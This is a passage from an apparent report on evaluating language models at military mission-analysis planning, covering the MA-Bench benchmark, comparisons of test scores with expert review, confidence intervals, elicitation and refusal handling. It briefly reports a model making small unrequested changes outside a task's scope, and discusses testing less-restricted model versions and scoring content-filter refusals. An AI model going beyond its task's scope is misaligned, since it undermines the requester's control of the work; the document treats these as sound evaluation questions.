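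### Code that passes its tests and still needs repair

Software developers can compare an automatic score with an expert's verdict on the finished product. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this with 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the original developers' tests, and passed those tests 38% of the time.

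METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions, each for a different task, and asked whether the project could accept the code as it stood. They judged that none was acceptable, including the four that had passed every test. All four failed to include adequate tests. Three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, two had other weaknesses in the code, and one did not properly do what the task required.

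Submissions that passed the tests were still closer to finished than the average submission. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair one that had passed, compared with 42 minutes across all 15. The original work had taken 1.3 hours on average, so even the better submissions left about a third of the work to do. These are rough estimates by people who had not written the original code, and both projects have unusually high standards. Four submissions is also a very small sample. Even if projects could accept half of all code that passes, four submissions in a row would be rejected about one time in 16.

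METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. Four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 proposed changes by five models and 47 by people, without knowing who or what had written each one. The projects had accepted all 47 human changes years before.

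The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%. On this scale, acceptance was 24 percentage points below the automatic score on average, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, which relies on a small sample of human changes, the gap would have been 35 points, and readers would have blamed the models for rejections that came from strict or inconsistent reviewers.

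The study also shows that scores can rise while the finished work becomes hardly more acceptable. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of changes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers accepted barely moved. The newer model more often wrote code that functioned correctly but that the maintainers did not want.

The size of the gap is out of date because the newest model in the study came out in 2025. Each model also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) advised against using the benchmark because of growing contamination, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. The method is still a good template for evaluating planning, where a brief might pass most of its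 rubric items and still take a staff two days to repair.

### Written tests and work in a laboratory

The gap between a test and practical work can be wider when somebody else has to use the model's answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks for eight weeks. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

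The main outcome was completing a core set of three tasks. Four of the people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of those without (6.6%), a difference that was not significant. Yet Hong and colleagues note that leading models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. In the written tests, experts choose the questions and phrase them in technical terms, and the model only has to answer. In the laboratory, novices had to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and carry out the work by hand. Forty per cent of the novices with language models never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A headquarters could have similar difficulty using a model that scores well on MA-Bench if its officers cannot tell which parts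 of a brief to distrust.

However, the trial does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks turned out to be far harder. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with models as without them, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

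People with models also got further. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of this group reached 21 of them. An evaluator who scored only the steps would have reported a benefit, even though the count of completed sets showed none. The step scores may be an early sign of a real effect, but they can't replace the count of people who finished. Participants also did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project, so even the completed sets don't fully test the whole undertaking. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence of how much today's models would help.

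*The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) compared attack plans made by teams of researchers playing hostile groups. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and the others had only the internet. Access to the model did not measurably change the operational risk. That finding is out of date because the models are several generations old. The design is still worth copying for military planning because it compares finished plans instead of answers to questions, and it includes the people who would be using the model.

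### What a study of MA-Bench would need

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say they have no human baseline because of the time people would need to write briefs, and they had their experts work on rubric items instead. They have published every model's briefs, so an evaluator can check the scores against finished work before any human team has written a brief.

Suppose the evaluator picks six scenarios and, for each one, briefs by six models with high, middling and low scores. Three planners who have never seen the rubrics read each of the 36 briefs alongside the packet. At two hours per reading, this takes 216 hours, or 27 working days, plus the time to read the packets. The planners answer three questions about each brief:

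- Would you start developing courses of action from this brief as it stands?
- How many hours would a staff need to repair it?
- How good is it overall, from 1 to 7?

The repair time is the most useful answer for a headquarters. The rating from 1 to 7 helps because a yes or no would hide most of the differences between briefs if planners are as strict as the maintainers in METR's study. Those maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes but judged the average human change to be about 90% of the way to acceptance.

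The evaluator then compares the ratings with the rubric scores within each scenario, because some packets are easier than others. The next table shows invented results for five briefs on Gulf Guardian.

| Brief | Rubric score | Inferred items passed | Planners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 30% | 3 |
| B | 0.51 | 45% | 5 |
| C | 0.48 | 60% | 6 |
| D | 0.45 | 35% | 4 |
| E | 0.34 | 20% | 2 |

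The rank correlation between the rubric score and the planners' rating is 0.30, because the brief with the highest score has only the fourth-highest rating. Ranking the briefs by the share of inferred items passed gives the same order as the planners' ratings, a correlation of 1. Five briefs are too few to decide which measure to use, but if this pattern held across all six scenarios, the evaluator should report the share of inferred items passed as the main result and stop ranking models by total rubric score.

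Human briefs cost much more. Two teams of five for each of the six scenarios, working for a week, come to 60 person-weeks. One team in each pair should consist of experienced planners and the other of officers with no training in joint planning, because a single human average cannot show whether the items need expertise. All the teams get the same packet, headings and word limit as the models, and nobody on them may have seen the rubric. The possible results lead to quite different conclusions about the best model's 62%:

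| Items right, experienced teams | Items right, junior teams | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 60% | The items need expertise, and the best model performs like a junior team |
| 85% | 85% | The items mostly need careful reading |
| 60% | 55% | Either the rubric asks for more than fits into 3,000 words, or it misses what experienced planners do well |

In the last case, if the planners rate the experienced teams' briefs far above the juniors', the rubric probably leaves out something important.

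The evaluator should mix the human briefs with the models' briefs so that the raters do not know which is which. MA-Bench's word limit can cut off a model's brief in the middle of a sentence, which would reveal that a model wrote it. Models should get a word count and a chance to shorten their drafts, as human writers already do. The evaluator can also put all the briefs into one template and ask the raters to guess who wrote each. If they guess right much more often than chance, their opinions of AI may have influenced the ratings.

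Even careful ratings of the briefs are opinions, so a stronger test would have other staffs use the briefs to plan. The evaluator would randomly give each staff a brief from either a model or a human team. The staff would develop courses of action from it, and planners who did not know the brief's source would judge them. If staffs using the model's briefs more often violated a restraint or overlooked a decision, those briefs had weaknesses that affected the planning. The staffs would need access to the packet, as they would in practice, and some would repair a poor brief without anyone noticing. The evaluator should therefore also record their hours, which could show the extra work.

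Such an experiment could easily end like the laboratory trial, with too few successes to compare. A pilot with one scenario and a few staffs would roughly show how often they produce a sound course of action. If nearly all fail or nearly all succeed, the evaluator should change the time limit or the scenario before paying for the full study.

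## Stating the result without claiming too much

Until someone runs such a study, evaluators have to describe MA-Bench's results without human scores for comparison. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report as their main result that the best of twenty models got 62% of the rubric items right. This is accurate, but readers can easily take it to mean that the model does 62% of a planner's job.

### Three scores for the same briefs

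The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, has three scores for the same thirty briefs:

| Measure | Score | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Items right | 61.8% | Requirements met and listed mistakes avoided |
| Positive items passed | 59.1% | Requirements met |
| Weighted score | 0.574 | The weight of the requirements met, minus penalties for mistakes |

An average rubric has 110 positive items and about 16 negative ones, which list mistakes. Muse Spark's briefs contained 3.5 of the listed mistakes on average, so they avoided more than three quarters of them. Counting the avoided mistakes as correct answers raises the total from 59% to 62%.

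Penalties lower the weighted score of a typical Muse Spark brief by about 0.03, since they add up to about 25 points and the positive items in an average rubric are worth 720. Before penalties, the model earned about 61% of the available weight, slightly more than the share of items it met, because it did better on the heavier ones.

None of these figures is a share of a planner's work. Reporting the no-fly zone takes a minute and working out which decision the operation depends on may take days, but each can count as a single item. An officer who receives the brief also doesn't know which 38% is wrong or missing, and may have to read the whole packet to find out. Mission analysis is also only one step of the planning process.

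An average over items also doesn't show how often a model completes a whole task. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, counts an attempt as a pass only if it satisfies 95% of the rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts, and Muse Spark 1.3 passes 3.6%. Mission analysis is different work, but probably no brief in MA-Bench would reach 95%, since even the best model's briefs lack two fifths of the requirements on average.

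### How long the headline stays true

"The best model" means the best of the twenty the researchers tested for their October 2026 paper. No MA-Bench scores have appeared for models released since then, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Scores from other tests cannot fill the gap. According to Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest, at 57%, on a new test of office work with drawings, scans and other visual files. This score is not comparable to Muse Spark's 62% because it leaves out the basic checks that models are expected to pass and counts only the harder criteria.

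Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have published the MA-Bench packets and rubrics, which were not findable on the public internet before the release. Later scores, unlike the first ones, will therefore need the caveat that models may have seen the answers in training. Evaluators will need new scenarios to distinguish better planning from memorization.

A pass in a human examination can mislead in the other direction. Boyce et al. (2026) had panels of faculty at the US Army War College give four models the college's oral comprehensive examination, and no faculty member failed any of them. One of the four was Gemini 3.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 41% of the items right on MA-Bench. The results are compatible because the examiners choose the questions in an oral examination. Unlike MA-Bench, the examination uses a scale that the examiners also use for people.

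### Thousands of verdicts but only ten scenarios

Muse Spark's score is based on 3,771 verdicts. If these were independent, the margin of error for its 62% would be about 1.5 percentage points. The published 95% interval for its weighted score is much wider, from 0.504 to 0.646.

The verdicts are not independent because items from one scenario share a packet. If a model misunderstands the order that starts the operation, it may fail twenty items at once. Some packets are also harder than others. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore treat the scenario as the unit of analysis and calculate the interval with a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

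1. Average the model's briefs within each scenario, which leaves ten scores.
2. Draw ten scenarios at random from the ten, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Average the ten scores drawn.
4. Repeat the draw thousands of times and sort the averages. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

Suppose the ten scores are 0.74, 0.70, 0.68, 0.63, 0.60, 0.56, 0.53, 0.49, 0.43 and 0.38, which average 0.574. One draw might include 0.74, 0.56 and 0.38 twice each and leave out 0.70, 0.63 and 0.49, for an average of 0.560. Over many draws, 95% of the averages would fall between about 0.50 and 0.64. These scores are invented, but their interval is nearly the same as Muse Spark's.

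More briefs per scenario would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from which scenarios are in the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same effect in a set of 70 scientific computing tasks. Ten attempts at each task still left a standard error of about four points, because a given model solved most tasks either almost always or almost never. MA-Bench's developers would need about forty scenarios to halve its intervals.

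Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the simple bootstrap understates the uncertainty when there are only ten scores. A standard small-sample formula gives the invented scores a margin of 0.085 instead of 0.07. The bootstrap also assumes the ten scenarios are a random sample of the crises a staff might face, and it leaves out disagreement between judges. For example, Muse Spark scores 0.597 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge.

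Muse Spark's interval overlaps with those of ten of the other nineteen models, including Grok 4.6 in second place with 0.540. The ranking therefore distinguishes the top models from the bottom ones, but not models in adjacent places.

Two models can differ even when their intervals overlap. All the models faced the same scenarios, so a hard scenario lowers every score. An evaluator can remove much of this shared variation by bootstrapping the difference between two scores in each scenario. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.485 with the word limit and 0.562 without it. The intervals for these two scores overlap, but the interval for the gain runs from 0.024 to 0.125, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use this method only to compare conditions for a single model. Anyone could use the published verdicts to compare Muse Spark with Grok in the same way.

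### Elicitation and lower bounds

Removing MA-Bench's 3,000-word limit matters far more than changing the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering:

| Model | Standard test | Low effort | High effort | No word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.514 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.699 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.485 | 0.459 | 0.467 | 0.562 |
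| GPT-5.4 | 0.370 | 0.391 | 0.415 | 0.493 |

Without the limit, scores rose by 0.098 on average, and eighteen of the twenty models scored higher. Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first. The two exceptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, wrote fewer than 1,800 words even with no limit.

GPT-6 Astra produced about 150 times as much reasoning at high effort as at low effort, but its score rose by only 0.008. The word limit applied in this comparison, so some models may have had no room for anything extra they worked out. The limit cannot fully explain the small gain, because GPT-6 Astra's briefs averaged more than 600 words below it.

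A flat or falling score can also come from the scoring rule. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1's score on the programming test FrontierCode fell at higher effort, although its code passed more correctness checks. With more effort, the model made more small, unrequested changes, and the test fails any change outside the task's scope. An evaluator who sees a score fall should read some outputs before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

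Which result to use depends on the claim. A headquarters that wants a brief its commander will read should use the result with the limit, which also tests whether the model can choose what to include. A regulator who wants to know what a model can work out should use the result without the limit. That regulator should treat even 0.699 as a lower bound, because the researchers did not let the model check its draft against the packet, revise it or divide the work among copies of itself, and any of these might raise the score.

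METR published guidelines in 2024 for deciding how much of a failure to blame on the model. They sort failures into three types:

| Type of failure | Possible example in planning | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to ability | The model miscounts its words and loses its last three sections | Fix it and rerun the test, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model has all the facts but misses the inference | Try to improve performance on practice tasks, then let any remaining failures count |
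| Trade-off: easy to fix here, but the fix would cause trouble elsewhere | The model describes the threat at such length that little room remains for decisions | Fix it during the test, or try to fix it on practice tasks and then let it count |

The planning examples are invented, and METR calls its recommendations informed guesses. The practice tasks have to be separate from the test. If an evaluator kept adjusting the prompt until the Gulf Guardian score rose, the score would partly measure the evaluator's knowledge of the rubric and would no longer be a lower bound on what the model can do with a new crisis.

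METR also wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Evaluators could not say this about Claude Opus 5's score of 0.514, because removing the limit raised it by 0.185.

### Refusals

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 50 briefs, and its provider's content filter cut off nine of them mid-sentence without a refusal message. These were all five briefs on Jagged Anvil and four of the five on Pacific Harrier. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded the fragments as they were, and the model scored 0.428. Without the nine briefs, it scores 0.510 over the remaining nine scenarios, about level with Claude Opus 5's 0.514 over all ten. A fair comparison would use the same nine scenarios for both models.

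The lower score suits a headquarters deciding whether to buy access to Fable 5.1, because a planning tool that stops working in two crises out of ten has a serious defect. But it is a poor measure of what the underlying model can do. Anthropic also offers Claude Mythos 5.1, which has identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) but fewer restrictions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. METR classes refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of further training is likely to remove them. A regulator would therefore want to test Mythos, or a version without safeguards.

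Some evaluators let another model answer when the first one refuses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports how much this affected the earlier Claude Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The firm Vals AI scored it at 93.18% when the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and at 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, because the first includes another model's answers and the second mostly reflects the filter behind the refusals.

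An evaluator should report the score with refusals counted as failures, the score on completed briefs, and the number of refusals in each scenario. The logs should also show what stopped the model. According to Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*, filter blocks and the model's own refusals both appear as "refusal", but a separate field shows which filter was responsible.

### What a report should disclose

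In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, which they revised with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each. Information earns credit only if it appears in the report itself rather than in another paper. The standard rates only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if its developers describe it honestly.

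McCaslin and colleagues wrote the criteria for chemical and biological tests, but most also apply to planning. The first six rows of the table adapt STREAM's groups, and the last three are additions for planning.

| Subject | What the report should state | MA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The claim that the test informs, and which scores would support or refute it | Clear purpose, no such scores |
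| Construction and grading | Number of items, who wrote them, how the judge compares with experts | 1,257 items by planning experts; kappa of 0.54 with the planners' majority |
| Elicitation | Model version, prompt, tools, effort, limits and refusals | One prompt, 3,000 words, medium effort or the provider's default, nine refusals |
| Performance | Score, interval, number of runs, results under other conditions | Ten scenarios, at least three briefs each; length and effort varied |
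| Baseline | Human scores, or the reason for their absence and another comparison | None, because a brief takes a team a week or more |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would overturn it, and any disagreement | A conclusion, but no result that would overturn it |
| Scores by tier | Pass rates for stated, assembled and inferred answers | 58%, 49% and 33% |
| Framing supplied | Everything the prompt told the model to look for | Twelve headings, and an instruction to name the decisive decision |
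| Steps not measured | The parts of the work that the score leaves out | Every later planning step, and whether a staff could use the brief |

Evaluators are most likely to neglect the "Purpose" row. Under STREAM, they should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one of its invented examples, a score below 60% on an easy multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks a skill, while a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it. Planning tests that supply the headings have the same asymmetry. A model that does badly despite the headings and serious elicitation probably cannot do the work alone, but one that does well may still depend on the headings.

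When a test has no human baseline, STREAM calls for another point of comparison. MA-Bench compares models only with one another. Two baselines would be easy to add: the 12% that a blank page scores, and the score of the packet itself when submitted as a brief.

### Four claims and what the evidence supports

A headline can include the task, the conditions, and whether anyone tested people, even though it has no room for nine rows of qualifications. The first three claims in this table are too strong, and the last is too weak.

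| Claim | A sentence that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "AI can do 62% of a military planner's job." | In a 2026 test of one planning step, the best of twenty models met 59% of the experts' requirements when told which headings to cover, and no human planners took the test. |
| "Muse Spark 1.3 is the best model for military planning." | Muse Spark 1.3 had the highest score for mission analysis briefs of up to 3,000 words, but its lead over the next models may be chance, and Claude Opus 5 came first without the limit. |
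| "AI plans twice as well as officers." | In a US Air Force experiment on one of 13 planning steps, 97% of the best tool's options were viable, compared with 48% for crews who worked under deliberate stress and without the tool's cleaned data. |
| "Language models cannot make planning judgements." | In single attempts at a short brief, sixteen models made a third of the inferences that experts had listed, and nobody has yet tested how many more they would make with direct questions or a chance to revise. |
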